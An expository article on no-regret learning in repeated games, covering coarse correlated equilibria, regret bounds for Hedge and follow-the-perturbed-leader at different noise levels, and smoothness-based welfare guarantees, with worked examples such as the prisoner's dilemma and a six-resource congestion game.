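# Social welfare when no-regret learners reach approximate coarse correlated equilibria, and the effect of the learners' noise

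## Games, social welfare, regret and coarse correlated equilibrium

In no-regret learning, players play the same game repeatedly, and each follows a rule that does, in the long run, about as well as the best single action the player could have stuck to. Their record of play approximates a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), a looser concept than Nash equilibrium. Research on social welfare in these games compares the players' combined welfare with the best they could have achieved together and with what an exact equilibrium would have given them. The amount of randomness in the learning rules also matters, because a rule needs some randomness to guarantee low regret against every possible opponent.

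### Games, welfare and the price of anarchy

A finite game has k players, each with a finite set of actions. An outcome s = (s₁, …, sₖ) lists the action each player chose, and player i receives a payoff or bears a cost Cᵢ(s) that may depend on every player's action. In a repeated game, the same players play the same game for T rounds and produce a history of outcomes s¹, …, sᵀ.

Social welfare is the sum of all players' payoffs, and the social cost C(s) of an outcome s is the sum of all their costs. Most formulas below use costs, so lower is better; with payoffs, the inequalities reverse. The optimum s* is the outcome with the lowest social cost, but individual players may be able to lower their own costs by deviating from it.

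The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of self-interest raising social cost. Suppose two players each have a cost of 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector has a cost of 0 and the other player has a cost of 7. Mutual cooperation is optimal, with a social cost of 2. But each player has a lower cost from defecting whatever the other does, so both defect, and the social cost is 10, five times the optimum. In *Worst-case equilibria*, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) proposed measuring this loss in general by the ratio of the worst Nash equilibrium's social cost to the optimal social cost, now called the price of anarchy.

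The ratio is never below 1 for costs, but conventions differ for payoffs. Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008), in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy*, divide the optimum by the equilibrium, which keeps the ratio at least 1. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, divides the equilibrium by the optimum. A price of 2 in the first paper therefore means the same loss as a price of 1/2 in the second.

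### Four kinds of equilibrium

Write s₋ᵢ for the actions of everyone except player i. An outcome s is a pure Nash equilibrium if no player can lower their cost by changing their own action alone:

Cᵢ(s) ≤ Cᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative action sᵢ′.

Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no such outcome. Every finite game does have a mixed Nash equilibrium, in which each player draws an action at random, independently of the others. If σ is the resulting distribution over outcomes, the condition holds in expectation:

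E[Cᵢ(s)] ≤ E[Cᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ)], with s drawn from σ = σ₁ × … × σₖ.

A mixed equilibrium can be hard to find even though it exists. Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm computes one in reasonable time for every two-player game, and learners who adjust to each other round by round cannot in general reach one quickly either.

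The correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, does without the independence. Imagine a mediator who draws an outcome s from a publicly known joint distribution σ and privately tells each player only their own part of it. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if obeying is always best, given what the player has just heard:

E[Cᵢ(s) | sᵢ] ≤ E[Cᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ) | sᵢ] for every i, every recommendation sᵢ and every alternative sᵢ′.

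Correlating players' actions can make everyone better off, as the game of Chicken shows. Suppose two players get 6 each if both yield and 0 each if both dare, and if only one dares, that player gets 7 and the other gets 2. The Nash equilibrium with the highest total welfare is the mixed one, which gives the pair about 9.33. A mediator can raise the total to 10.5 by recommending that both yield half the time, that only the first player dare a quarter of the time, and that only the second dare the remaining quarter. A player told to yield expects 14/3 from either yielding or daring, so has nothing to gain by disobeying. The total is highest, at 12, when both always yield, but no mediator can sustain this because each player would dare.

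A coarse correlated equilibrium weakens the condition once more. The player must decide before hearing the recommendation whether to follow it or to commit to one fixed action:

E[Cᵢ(s)] ≤ E[Cᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ)] for every i and every sᵢ′, with s drawn from any joint distribution σ.

This is the mixed Nash inequality, except that σ need not be a product of independent distributions. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) credits the concept to Moulin and Vial in 1978. Some writers call the set of all CCEs the Hannan set, after Hannan, who developed an early no-regret algorithm in the 1950s.

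In an ε-CCE, a player can gain at most ε by switching to a fixed action, so the right-hand side becomes E[Cᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ)] + ε. Here ε is an amount of cost or payoff. Roughgarden instead multiplies the right-hand side by 1 + ε, which makes ε a fraction of the cost. If the best fixed action would cost 1.5, his ε of 0.1 corresponds to an additive ε of 0.15, and a bound stated in one convention needs this conversion before it is used in the other.

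Every pure Nash equilibrium is a mixed one, every mixed one is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a CCE. A CCE whose distribution is a product is also a mixed Nash equilibrium. According to the lecture notes for SUTD's *Topics in Games, Learning, and Optimization*, the set of CCEs is a convex polytope, so a finite list of linear inequalities describes it, and any weighted average of two CCEs is also a CCE. Monnot and Piliouras prove in *Limits and limitations of no-regret learning in games* that when every player has only two actions, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria are the same.

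### Four players and six resources

Roughgarden gives a small game in which all four sets differ. Four players each choose one of six resources, numbered 0 to 5, and a player's cost is the number of players, including themselves, who chose the same resource.

The pure Nash equilibria are exactly the assignments in which the four players occupy different resources, and each player's cost is 1. If two players shared a resource, the four players would occupy at most three resources, so one of the pair could move to an empty resource and reduce its cost from at least 2 to 1. The social cost at equilibrium is 4, which is optimal.

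Now suppose each player picks a resource uniformly at random. Whichever resource a player picks, the expected number of other players there is 3 × 1/6 = 1/2, so every action has an expected cost of 3/2 and no player can do better by switching. This is a mixed Nash equilibrium with an expected social cost of 6.

The uniform distribution over all outcomes in which one resource has two players and two others have one each is a correlated equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium. Each player is equally likely to be in the pair, with cost 2, or alone, with cost 1, so the average cost is again 3/2. Now suppose a player is recommended one resource but considers switching to another. If the player was in the pair, the two players on other resources are spread over five resources, an average of 2/5 on each. If the player was alone, there are three such players, an average of 3/5 on each. Since the two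 cases are equally likely, the expected cost of switching is 1 + 1/2 = 3/2, the same as following the recommendation.

The final distribution keeps only those outcomes in which the occupied resources are {0, 2, 4} or {1, 3, 5}. It is a CCE because, for a player who commits in advance to any one resource, the expected number of other players there is 1/2, which gives an expected cost of 3/2, the same as following the mediator. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to use resource 2 can infer that all the odd-numbered resources are empty and move to resource 3, at a cost of 1.

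No CCE of this game is worse than that. In a CCE, a player's cost is at most the cost of each of the six fixed actions, so it is at most their average. The three other players each use one of the six resources, so this average is 1 + 3/6 = 3/2. The same reasoning gives an upper bound of 3/2 + ε for an ε-CCE. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 for pure equilibria and 3/2 for each of the three larger sets.

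The game is also an example of a potential game, a class in which learning tends to behave better than elsewhere. In a potential game one common function Φ on outcomes records every player's gain from changing action:

Φ(s) − Φ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ) = Cᵢ(s) − Cᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ).

Here Φ adds 1 + 2 + … + x for each resource with x players on it. When two players share a resource and the other two sit alone, Φ is 5. If one of the pair moves to an empty resource, Φ drops by 1, to 4, and so does the mover's cost, from 2 to 1. Social cost drops by 2, from 6 to 4, because the player left behind also gains. The change in Φ therefore matches the mover's change in cost, but Φ is not in general the social cost. In a finite potential game, players who make improving moves one at a time always reach a pure Nash equilibrium, because Φ falls with every move and cannot fall forever.

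### From low regret to an approximate equilibrium

Mediators are rare in practice, and the interest of CCEs comes largely from the fact that learners produce them without one. The link is regret. Player i's regret after T rounds is the average cost they actually paid, minus the average cost of the best single action in hindsight:

Regretᵢ = (1/T) Σₜ Cᵢ(sᵗ) − min over sᵢ′ of (1/T) Σₜ Cᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢᵗ).

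A no-regret algorithm drives this quantity to zero or below as T grows, whatever the other players do. The comparison holds the others' past actions fixed and ignores how they might have reacted to a different choice, so low regret does not indicate high welfare. For example, two prisoners who cooperate in every round achieve the social optimum but have a regret of 1 each, because constant defection against the same opponent would have reduced each player's cost from 1 to 0. Two prisoners who always defect have no regret, despite their lower welfare.

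Suppose now that every player's regret is at most ε. Let σ be the empirical distribution of play, which picks one of the T rounds uniformly at random and returns its outcome. Then

E[Cᵢ(s)] = (1/T) Σₜ Cᵢ(sᵗ) and E[Cᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ)] = (1/T) Σₜ Cᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢᵗ).

Regretᵢ is the largest gap, over all alternatives sᵢ′, between E[Cᵢ(s)] and E[Cᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ)]. It is at most ε for every player, so E[Cᵢ(s)] ≤ E[Cᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ)] + ε for every i and sᵢ′, which is the definition of an ε-CCE. Conversely, if the history is an ε-CCE, no player's regret exceeds ε. Many authors count total regret and divide by T later. *Algorithmic Game Theory*, a set of lecture notes from Bonn, assumes a total of at most εT and reaches the same conclusion. If regrets differ between players, ε is the largest of them.

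When the players randomise, the argument also applies to their mixed strategies, averaged over rounds. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (2026) uses this step to turn a regret bound that holds when all players use one particular algorithm into a CCE error that shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The players draw independently within each round, but the average over rounds is usually correlated, without a mediator, because they respond to a shared history. If two players both choose A in one round and both choose B in the next, the average puts half its weight on each matching pair and none on a mismatch.

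Monnot and Piliouras show that low regret alone does not rule out any CCE. Given any CCE, they construct a list of outcomes whose frequencies match the CCE's probabilities, and the players cycle through it. Each player switches to an ordinary no-regret algorithm if anyone deviates from the list. This guarantees each player vanishing regret against any opponents, and if everyone follows the list, the history of play converges to the chosen CCE. These algorithms are artificial, so the result does not show which equilibria common algorithms reach.

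### The average and the single round

The result concerns the whole history of play, and the actions in any one round may look nothing like an equilibrium. In Hartline's example, two players in a version of rock-paper-scissors respond to each other in turn and cycle forever through the same six pairs of actions. The empirical distribution of those pairs converges to a correlated equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes a similar point about fictitious play, in which each player responds optimally to the opponent's past frequencies. In matching pennies (one player wins if two coins match, the other if they differ), the average frequencies approach equilibrium, but the action played in every round is as exploitable as possible.

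These cases are not unusual. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1964 that fictitious play fails to converge to Nash equilibrium in some games, and *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) notes that his finding also applies to multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret algorithm. According to *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025), a broad class of no-regret dynamics keeps orbiting even in two-player zero-sum games.

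Averaging each player's strategy separately can also mislead, because welfare depends on the joint frequencies of actions. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) describes chaotic play in which each player's average strategy converges to a Nash equilibrium, while the joint frequencies of pairs of actions converge to a correlated equilibrium with different values. In the six-resource game, four players who rotate through the resources one step apart visit each resource equally often, and each always has a cost of 1. If they instead choose independently and uniformly at random, their individual frequencies are the same but each has an average cost of 3/2.

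Average welfare does not depend on whether play settles, because the average social cost of the history equals the expected social cost under its empirical distribution. But individual rounds can be much worse than the average. For example, the four players could all choose the same resource in one round out of six, a different resource each time, and rotate without collisions in the other five. Over 36 rounds, each player's average cost is (4 + 5 × 1)/6 = 3/2. Any fixed resource would also have given an average cost of 3/2, so regret is zero. The average social cost is 6, but it reaches 16 in every sixth round. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the people affected experience the average cost or the cost of individual rounds.

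### Three comparisons

Claims about the welfare of learned play can refer to three different yardsticks, and results for one seldom transfer to another.

The price of total anarchy, named by Blum and colleagues, compares the worst no-regret history with the optimum. It is never smaller than the price of anarchy, because players at a Nash equilibrium have no regret, so their play is also a no-regret history. The two prices are equal in several classes of games. The usual proof uses smoothness, an inequality on the game's costs.

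The same history can look quite different when compared with exact equilibria. Monnot and Piliouras define the price of learning as the cost of the worst CCE divided by that of the worst Nash equilibrium, and the value of learning as the cost of the best Nash equilibrium divided by that of the best CCE. With two players and two actions each, the price of learning is at most 2, but in slightly larger games neither ratio is bounded. In the prisoner's dilemma above, mutual defection is the only CCE, so both ratios equal 1 and learning does as well as equilibrium, although the cost is still five times the optimum.

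The remaining comparison is between noise levels, with the same game and algorithm but more or less randomness in the choices. Worst-case bounds tell us little about which noise level gives the lower cost. Suppose that in the six-resource game every player has a regret of at most 0.01 under one noise setting and at most 0.1 under a noisier one. The guarantee places the average cost per player between 1 and 1.51 for the less noisy learners, and between 1 and 1.6 for the noisier ones. These ranges overlap almost entirely, and the noisier learners may well have the lower average cost.

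## How the noise setting determines regret

For standard no-regret algorithms, a formula gives the largest possible regret at each noise level. Regret can be high when there is too much noise or too little. In this section, a player has n actions with costs between 0 and 1 and plays T rounds. Unless stated otherwise, the player learns after each round what every action would have cost. The cost of action a in round t is cₜ(a), and its total cost over the first t rounds is Lₜ(a).

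### Why a learner needs noise

The simplest learning rule, follow the leader, always plays the action with the lowest total cost so far. Kalai and Vempala (2005), in *Efficient algorithms for online decision problems*, give a two-action example in which it fails. The costs are (0, 1/2) in the first round and then alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The player therefore incurs a cost of 1 in every round after the first, because the leading action is always the one with the higher cost that round. Playing the same action in every round would have cost about 1/2 per round, so the player's regret per round approaches 1/2.

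Any deterministic rule can have high regret against an opponent who knows it. In each round, the opponent predicts the player's next action and assigns it a loss of 1 and every other action a loss of 0. Over T rounds, the player's total loss is T. The total losses of the n actions also sum to T, because only one action has a loss in each round, so the best fixed action has a total loss of at most T/n. Regret per round is therefore at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.9 with ten actions.

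### Hedge and follow the perturbed leader

Hedge, which grew out of work by Littlestone and Warmuth (1994) and Freund and Schapire (1997), randomises as follows:

1. Set every action's total cost to 0.
2. In round t, give each action a the weight exp(−η Lₜ₋₁(a)).
3. Draw an action with probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.
4. Observe every action's cost, add it to that action's total, and return to step 2.

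The learning rate η controls how strongly past costs affect Hedge's choice of action. Suppose one action's total cost so far is 10 higher than another's. With η = 0.043, Hedge plays the worse action about 65% as often as the better one, and with η = 0.43, about 1.4% as often. At η = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as η grows Hedge approaches follow-the-leader.

Follow the perturbed leader (FTPL) instead adds noise to the totals:

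1. Set every action's total cost to 0.
2. In round t, draw an independent random number Z(a) for each action.
3. Play the action with the lowest value of Lₜ₋₁(a) − s·Z(a), where s is the perturbation size.
4. Observe every action's cost, add it to that action's total, and return to step 2.

Hartline notes that Hedge is equivalent to a version of FTPL with Gumbel noise, a distribution for which the probability that Z is at most x is exp(−e⁻ˣ). To see why, imagine that each action has an alarm clock that rings after a random, exponentially distributed time, at an average rate of exp(−L(a)/s). The negative logarithm of the ringing time then has the same distribution as −L(a)/s + Z(a). The action with the lowest perturbed cost is therefore the one whose clock rings first. The chance that a given clock rings first is its rate divided by the sum of the rates, so

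P(play a) = exp(−L(a)/s) / Σ_b exp(−L(b)/s).

These are Hedge's probabilities with learning rate η = 1/s, so doubling the perturbation size s has the same effect as halving the learning rate. Logit response applies the same exponential formula to current payoffs instead of accumulated totals.

The equivalence with Hedge in repeated play requires fresh noise in every round. If the player draws the noise once and keeps it, the probabilities in any single round are the same against a fixed sequence of costs, but the choices in different rounds are no longer independent. Kalai and Vempala note that an opponent who watches these choices could work out the noise and exploit it. Opponents in a repeated game react to past play, so FTPL needs new noise each round. When nobody reacts, a player who reuses noise rarely changes action, which helps if switching is penalized.

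### Deriving the bound for Hedge

The proof tracks the sum of the weights, Wₜ = Σ_a exp(−η Lₜ(a)), which starts at n. Let ℓₜ be the player's expected cost in round t, and let L* be the total cost of the best fixed action. The sum of the weights is at least the weight of the best action, so

W_T ≥ exp(−η L*).

In each round, the sum shrinks by a factor that depends on the player's expected cost. If pₜ(a) is the probability of playing a, then

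Wₜ / Wₜ₋₁ = Σ_a pₜ(a) exp(−η cₜ(a)) ≤ exp(−η ℓₜ + η²/8).

The inequality is Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about random quantities that stay within an interval of length 1. Multiplying over all T rounds gives

W_T ≤ n · exp(−η Σₜ ℓₜ + η²T/8).

Combining the two inequalities for W_T, taking logarithms and dividing by η gives the bound on total regret:

Σₜ ℓₜ − L* ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT/8.

The upper bound on regret is smallest at η = √(8 ln n / T), where it equals √(T ln n / 2). Regret per round is then at most √(ln n / (2T)), so halving this bound takes four times as many rounds.

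If every player uses Hedge, the average of their mixed strategies over the T rounds is an ε-CCE, with ε no larger than the highest of these per-round bounds. Actual regret may be much lower than the bound. The bound also gives no information about welfare, which can be low even when no player has regret, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

The bound applies to expected cost, and the actions a player draws can cost more. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits the excess to √(T ln 20 / 2) with 95% probability, which is about 0.012 per round over 10,000 rounds. The realised history of play can therefore have a larger ε than the average of the mixed strategies.

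### Too much noise and too little

The term (ln n)/η is the regret from learning slowly. Suppose one action always has loss 0 and the others always have loss 1. After t rounds, Hedge still plays one of the worse actions with probability (n − 1)/(n − 1 + e^(ηt)). Over a long game, these probabilities sum to about (ln n)/η. With a lower learning rate, the player keeps trying clearly worse actions for longer.

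The term ηT/8 is the regret from overreacting. Suppose that half of the actions have loss 1 in odd rounds and the other half have loss 1 in even rounds, with loss 0 otherwise. Before each odd round, all actions have the same total loss, so Hedge's expected loss in that round is 1/2. In the next round, Hedge favours the half that just had loss 0. That half now has loss 1, so the expected loss is about 1/2 + η/4. Any fixed action has a total loss of 1 over the two rounds, so regret grows by about η/4 per pair of rounds, or about ηT/8 over T rounds.

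With n = 10 and T = 10,000, the best learning rate is √(8 × 2.303 / 10,000) ≈ 0.043, which guarantees a regret of at most 0.011 per round. The equivalent Gumbel noise has a perturbation size of about 23. The table compares this setting with learning rates ten times lower and ten times higher.

| Learning rate η | Perturbation size 1/η | Regret per round, one action always free | Regret per round, alternating costs | Upper bound |
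|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0043 | 233 | 0.054 | 0.0005 | 0.054 |
| 0.043 | 23 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| 0.43 | 2.3 | 0.0006 | 0.053 | 0.054 |

The highest and lowest learning rates have the same upper bound on regret, but which has lower regret depends on the costs. When one action always has zero cost, the learner with the highest rate, which is the least noisy, has about a ninetieth of the regret of the noisiest. When costs alternate, the noisiest learner has lower regret. Doubling or halving the best learning rate η raises the bound by only a quarter, so small errors in η matter little.

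Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, show that the bound cannot be improved for Hedge when n is even and T is large. Their worst case combines the two patterns. Costs alternate until the last T^(3/4) rounds, when a single action stays ahead. In the example, costs alternate for 9,000 rounds and one action stays ahead for the last 1,000. At the best learning rate, the player's total regret is about 102, close to the upper bound of 107.

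Gravin and colleagues also find that lowering the learning rate during the game does not improve the worst-case regret. Even if the player varies the rate arbitrarily from round to round, or draws it at random, the worst-case regret is at least two-thirds of √(T ln n / 2) for even n. A decreasing rate is still useful when the player does not know T in advance and so cannot calculate the best fixed rate.

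Easier environments may favour less noise than the worst-case formula recommends. Foster, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Learning in Games*, use a bound in which the overreaction term depends on the player's own cost instead of the number of rounds. With learning rate η, Hedge satisfies

(1 − η) Σₜ ℓₜ ≤ L* + (ln n)/η.

Suppose that the best of ten actions has a total cost of only 100 over 10,000 rounds. With η = 0.15, this formula limits the player's total cost to 136, and therefore total regret to 36. This bound is about a third of the general guarantee of 107, and the learning rate is more than three times higher. If every player uses a high learning rate, however, their reactions to each other may make play unstable.

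### Bounds for other kinds of noise

Kalai and Vempala prove their main additive bound for noise drawn uniformly between 0 and s, which is added to each total. They imagine a player who knows the current round's costs before choosing. Without noise, this player would do at least as well as the best fixed action. Noise can make the player misjudge which action is best, but this adds at most D·s to the player's total cost, where D is the largest distance between two decisions.

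The real player differs from the imaginary one only in not knowing the current round's costs. If those costs add up to at most A, the two players' perturbed totals have distributions that overlap except for a fraction A/s. Outside the overlap, the difference in cost is at most R, the largest possible cost in a round. Adding up over T rounds gives

total regret ≤ RAT/s + D·s.

The best perturbation size is s = √(RAT/D), which keeps total regret to at most 2√(DRAT). For a choice among n separate actions, R = 1 and A = n. The general definition of D gives D = 2, but Kalai and Vempala use D = 1, which is enough here because two random numbers between 0 and s differ by at most s. These values give s = √(nT) and total regret of at most 2√(nT). In the example, s is about 316 and regret is at most 0.063 per round, roughly six times Hedge's bound.

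Exponentially distributed noise gives a better bound, which grows with the logarithm of n. Kalai and Vempala's analysis gives a total regret of at most T/s + s·ln n, where s is now the mean of the noise. The best mean is √(T/ln n), about 66 in the example, which keeps the regret per round to at most 0.030. The constant is larger than in Hedge's bound, but the growth with n and T is the same.

When T is unknown, the player can scale the uniform noise with √t, which raises Kalai and Vempala's best additive bound by a factor of √2. The noise still shrinks relative to the totals, which can grow in proportion to t.

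FTPL is also practical in some problems where Hedge would be too slow. A road network may have exponentially many routes, so keeping a weight for each one is impossible. FTPL only needs to add noise to the total travel time on each road and find the shortest route. *Algorithmic Aspects of Strategic Trading* (Kearns and Shi, 2025) uses FTPL for traders with exponentially many possible buying schedules.

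Economists have long studied similar random choices under the name of random utility models, in which a person picks the option with the highest sum of a fixed value and a random shock. Melo (2025), in *Learning in Random Utility Models via Online Decision Problems*, proves a regret bound for a broad class of such models, including ones in which the shocks to similar actions are correlated. The shocks must have mean zero and a density that covers all possible values, and the choice probabilities must not change too abruptly as the totals change. For payoffs between −1 and 1, the bound is

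total regret ≤ s·E[max_a Z(a)] + K·T/(2s),

where K measures how sensitive the choice probabilities are to the totals. (Melo writes η for the noise scale s, the reverse of its meaning in Hedge.) The first term grows with the noise and the second shrinks with it, as in Hedge's bound. With Gumbel noise, the best choice of s gives √(2T ln n). This is twice the earlier bound for Hedge because the payoffs cover twice the range.

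Correlation between the shocks to different actions weakens the regret guarantee. In one family of models, actions are divided into groups, and each group has a parameter λ between 0 and 1 that describes how independent its shocks are. The bound matches the one for Gumbel noise when every λ is 1, and is √3 times as large when the lowest λ is 1/2. Players can use different noise distributions and still reach an approximate CCE together. Melo states the error as the largest total regret, which must be divided by the number of rounds, T, to give the per-round error ε.

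### Learners who see only their own payoffs

In many games, players observe the loss from the action they chose but not the losses other actions would have given. They therefore have to keep exploring, which means sometimes trying actions that look bad. A player who abandons an action after a few poor rounds will never find out if it later becomes the best one.

Hedge can use estimates in place of the missing costs. The estimate for the chosen action is its observed cost divided by the probability of choosing it, and the estimate for every other action is 0. For example, if the player chooses an action with probability 0.01 and its cost is 0.5, the estimate is 50 in rounds when the player picks it and 0 otherwise. The estimate averages 0.5, the true cost, but a single estimate of 50 can change the weights drastically.

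The simplest remedy is to choose uniformly at random in a fixed share γ of rounds and follow Hedge in the rest. Every action then has a probability of at least γ/n, so no estimate exceeds n/γ. The player's regret becomes a weighted average of Hedge's regret and the regret of choosing uniformly, so exploration adds at most γ per round. If one of ten actions always has a loss of 0 and the others have a loss of 1, exploring in 5% of rounds contributes 0.045 to regret per round, however long the game lasts. γ must shrink as T grows for regret per round to vanish.

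Exploration does not improve the regret bound for a player who already sees every action's cost. In the full-information example, a 5% exploration share would raise Hedge's regret bound from 0.011 to about 0.060, a slightly larger increase than a tenfold error in the learning rate would cause.

Hartline derives a guarantee for learners with limited feedback by setting both the learning rate and the share of rounds spent exploring to (n ln n / T)^(1/3). Regret per round is then at most three times this value. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the learner explores in 13% of rounds and its regret per round is at most 0.40. A more careful analysis by Auer and colleagues, which Hartline also reports, lowers the bound to 2.63√(n ln n / T), or 0.13 in this example, which is still about twelve times the bound with full information.

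### Faster learning when everyone learns

The bounds so far hold even if opponents choose the worst possible costs. When all players use learning algorithms, their behaviour usually changes gradually, so the last round's costs predict the next round's well. Optimistic Hedge therefore counts the last round twice, giving each action the weight exp(−η(Lₜ₋₁(a) + cₜ₋₁(a))).

In Melo's analysis of this kind of algorithm, the overreaction term grows with the sum of the squared prediction errors instead of with T. If the predictions are accurate, the player can react more strongly to past costs without adding much regret, so the best noise level is lower and the player can learn faster.

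Syrgkanis and colleagues proved the first general result of this kind in 2015. *Cautious Optimism* (Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina, 2025) recounts that when all players use optimistic algorithms, each player's total regret grows at most in proportion to T^(1/4), compared with √T against arbitrary opponents. With a different learning rate, the sum of all players' regrets stays bounded however long they play. One player's regret may still grow without bound, because another's negative regret can offset it in the sum. ε depends on the player with the highest regret.

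*Cautious Optimism* addresses this imbalance by changing the noise level during play. When a player has done much better than any fixed action would have, the algorithm lowers that player's learning rate, which moves their choices closer to uniform and keeps the game predictable for the others. Each player's total regret then grows only in proportion to log T, and the sum over all players remains bounded with the same settings. Against arbitrary opponents, the algorithm's regret still grows no faster than about √T. When every player uses the algorithm from *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, the regret bound does not grow with T.

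These rates describe very long games, and in shorter ones the constants matter more. At T = 10,000, T^(1/4) is 10 and ln T is 9.2, so the improvement is negligible. The conditions in Soleymani and colleagues' theorem make the coefficient of ln T at least 107, so their bound on total regret after 10,000 rounds is no better than about 980. With ten actions, ordinary Hedge guarantees at most 107 over the same number of rounds, and the new guarantee becomes stronger only after about two million rounds at the earliest. The algorithm may perform much better in practice, but the theorem does not prove that it does.

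The fast rates also depend on what players observe. Foster and colleagues point out that Syrgkanis and colleagues assume each player learns the expected cost of every action, averaged over the other players' random choices. Real players see at most the costs given the actions the others actually took. Suppose two players each choose between two bins, and each player's cost is the number of players in their bin. If both choose uniformly at random, the bins' expected costs are equal and never change, so players can predict them perfectly. The realised costs change whenever the other player happens to switch bins, so the last round's costs don't help predict the next round's.

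Foster and colleagues show that players can still learn fast from realised costs if their cost is compared slightly less strictly with that of the best fixed action. In their bound for ordinary Hedge, given above, the player's cost is multiplied by 1 − η, and the error term, (ln n)/η, does not grow with T. With η = 0.05 and ten actions, 95% of the player's total cost is at most the total cost of the best fixed action plus about 46. Over 10,000 rounds, this error is less than 0.005 per round.

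## How low regret yields a welfare guarantee

A regret bound describes the learning algorithm, so it cannot limit social cost unless we also know something about the game. In the prisoner's dilemma above, players with no regret incur five times the optimal social cost, and changing the game's costs can make that ratio arbitrarily large. We need to know how much players' actions can raise each other's costs. Smoothness measures this with two numbers, λ and μ, and gives a bound that holds for no-regret play as well as for Nash equilibria.

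### The smoothness inequality

Roughgarden calls a game with costs (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every two outcomes s and s*,

Σᵢ Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s),

where λ > 0 and μ < 1. Each term on the left is the cost to one player of moving alone from s to their own part of s*, while everyone else stays where they are.

In the six-resource game, for example, let s* be an optimal outcome, with four players on four different resources. A player who moves to their resource in s* pays 1 plus the number of other players already there. Each of the four players occupies only one resource, so these other players add at most 4 to the sum. The left-hand side is therefore at most 8, which is 2·C(s*), and the inequality holds with λ = 2 and μ = 0. (This only covers optimal s*, but the proofs need no other case.)

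For a pure Nash equilibrium s, the bound takes one line:

C(s) = Σᵢ Cᵢ(s) ≤ Σᵢ Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s).

The first inequality follows from the equilibrium condition and the second from smoothness. Moving μ·C(s) to the left and dividing by 1 − μ gives C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(s*).

For a CCE, with s drawn from the joint distribution σ, the proof has the same steps in expectation:

1. E[C(s)] = Σᵢ E[Cᵢ(s)], by the definition of social cost.
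2. Σᵢ E[Cᵢ(s)] ≤ Σᵢ E[Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ)], because no player gains by switching in advance to sᵢ*.
3. Σᵢ E[Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ)] ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·E[C(s)], by smoothness.

Only step 2 uses the equilibrium condition. That step is valid because sᵢ* is a fixed action, and a CCE rules out only deviations to a fixed action. If the deviation depended on the other players' actions, the proof could still work for pure Nash equilibria but not for CCEs. Step 3 requires smoothness to hold for every outcome s, because a CCE can assign positive probability to outcomes that are far from any equilibrium.

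For games with payoffs Πᵢ and social welfare W, the condition is

Σᵢ Πᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) ≥ λ·W(s*) − μ·W(s),

and the same steps show that every CCE has at least λ/(1 + μ) of the optimal welfare.

### Adding the players' regrets

Learners in a finite game usually have some regret left. If player i's regret per round is rᵢ, their average cost is at most rᵢ more than the average cost of always playing sᵢ*. Step 2 then holds with an error of r₁ + … + rₖ, and rearranging as before gives

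average social cost ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(s*) + (r₁ + … + rₖ)/(1 − μ).

This holds after any number of rounds and for any algorithms. When μ = 1/3, each unit of regret can add 1.5 units to the bound on social cost.

The welfare guarantee depends only on the sum of the players' regrets. The optimistic algorithms that keep this sum bounded therefore have a welfare error that shrinks in proportion to 1/T, even if one player's regret shrinks more slowly.

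*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* uses the theorem to recommend checking once that the game is smooth, letting the learners run independently, and treating any loss larger than the price of anarchy as a failure of learning. The formula also gives a minimum size for that failure. Suppose the optimum is 2, λ/(1 − μ) is 5/2 and μ is 1/3, but the average social cost is 5.5. This is 0.5 above the limit of 5 for players with no regret, so the players' regrets must add up to at least (1 − 1/3) × 0.5 ≈ 0.33 per round.

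### Congestion games with affine costs

In a congestion game, each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads along a route, and pays the cost of each one. The costs are affine if a resource with x users costs each of them ax + b, where a and b are not negative. The proof that these games are smooth relies on a fact about whole numbers y and z that are at least 0:

y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

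Suppose a resource has x users in s and x* users in s*. In the sum on the left of the smoothness inequality, x* players move to this resource, and each finds at most x + 1 users there, including themselves. The resource therefore contributes at most (a(x + 1) + b)x*. Applying the inequality with y = x* and z = x gives

(a(x + 1) + b)x* ≤ (5/3)(ax* + b)x* + (1/3)(ax + b)x.

Summing this over all resources gives (5/3)·C(s*) + (1/3)·C(s), so the game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth. The price of anarchy for CCEs is therefore at most (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2, for any number of players or resources.

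Roughgarden also shows that, in the limit, no-regret play in these games has a cost no higher than the lowest possible cost with two copies of every player.

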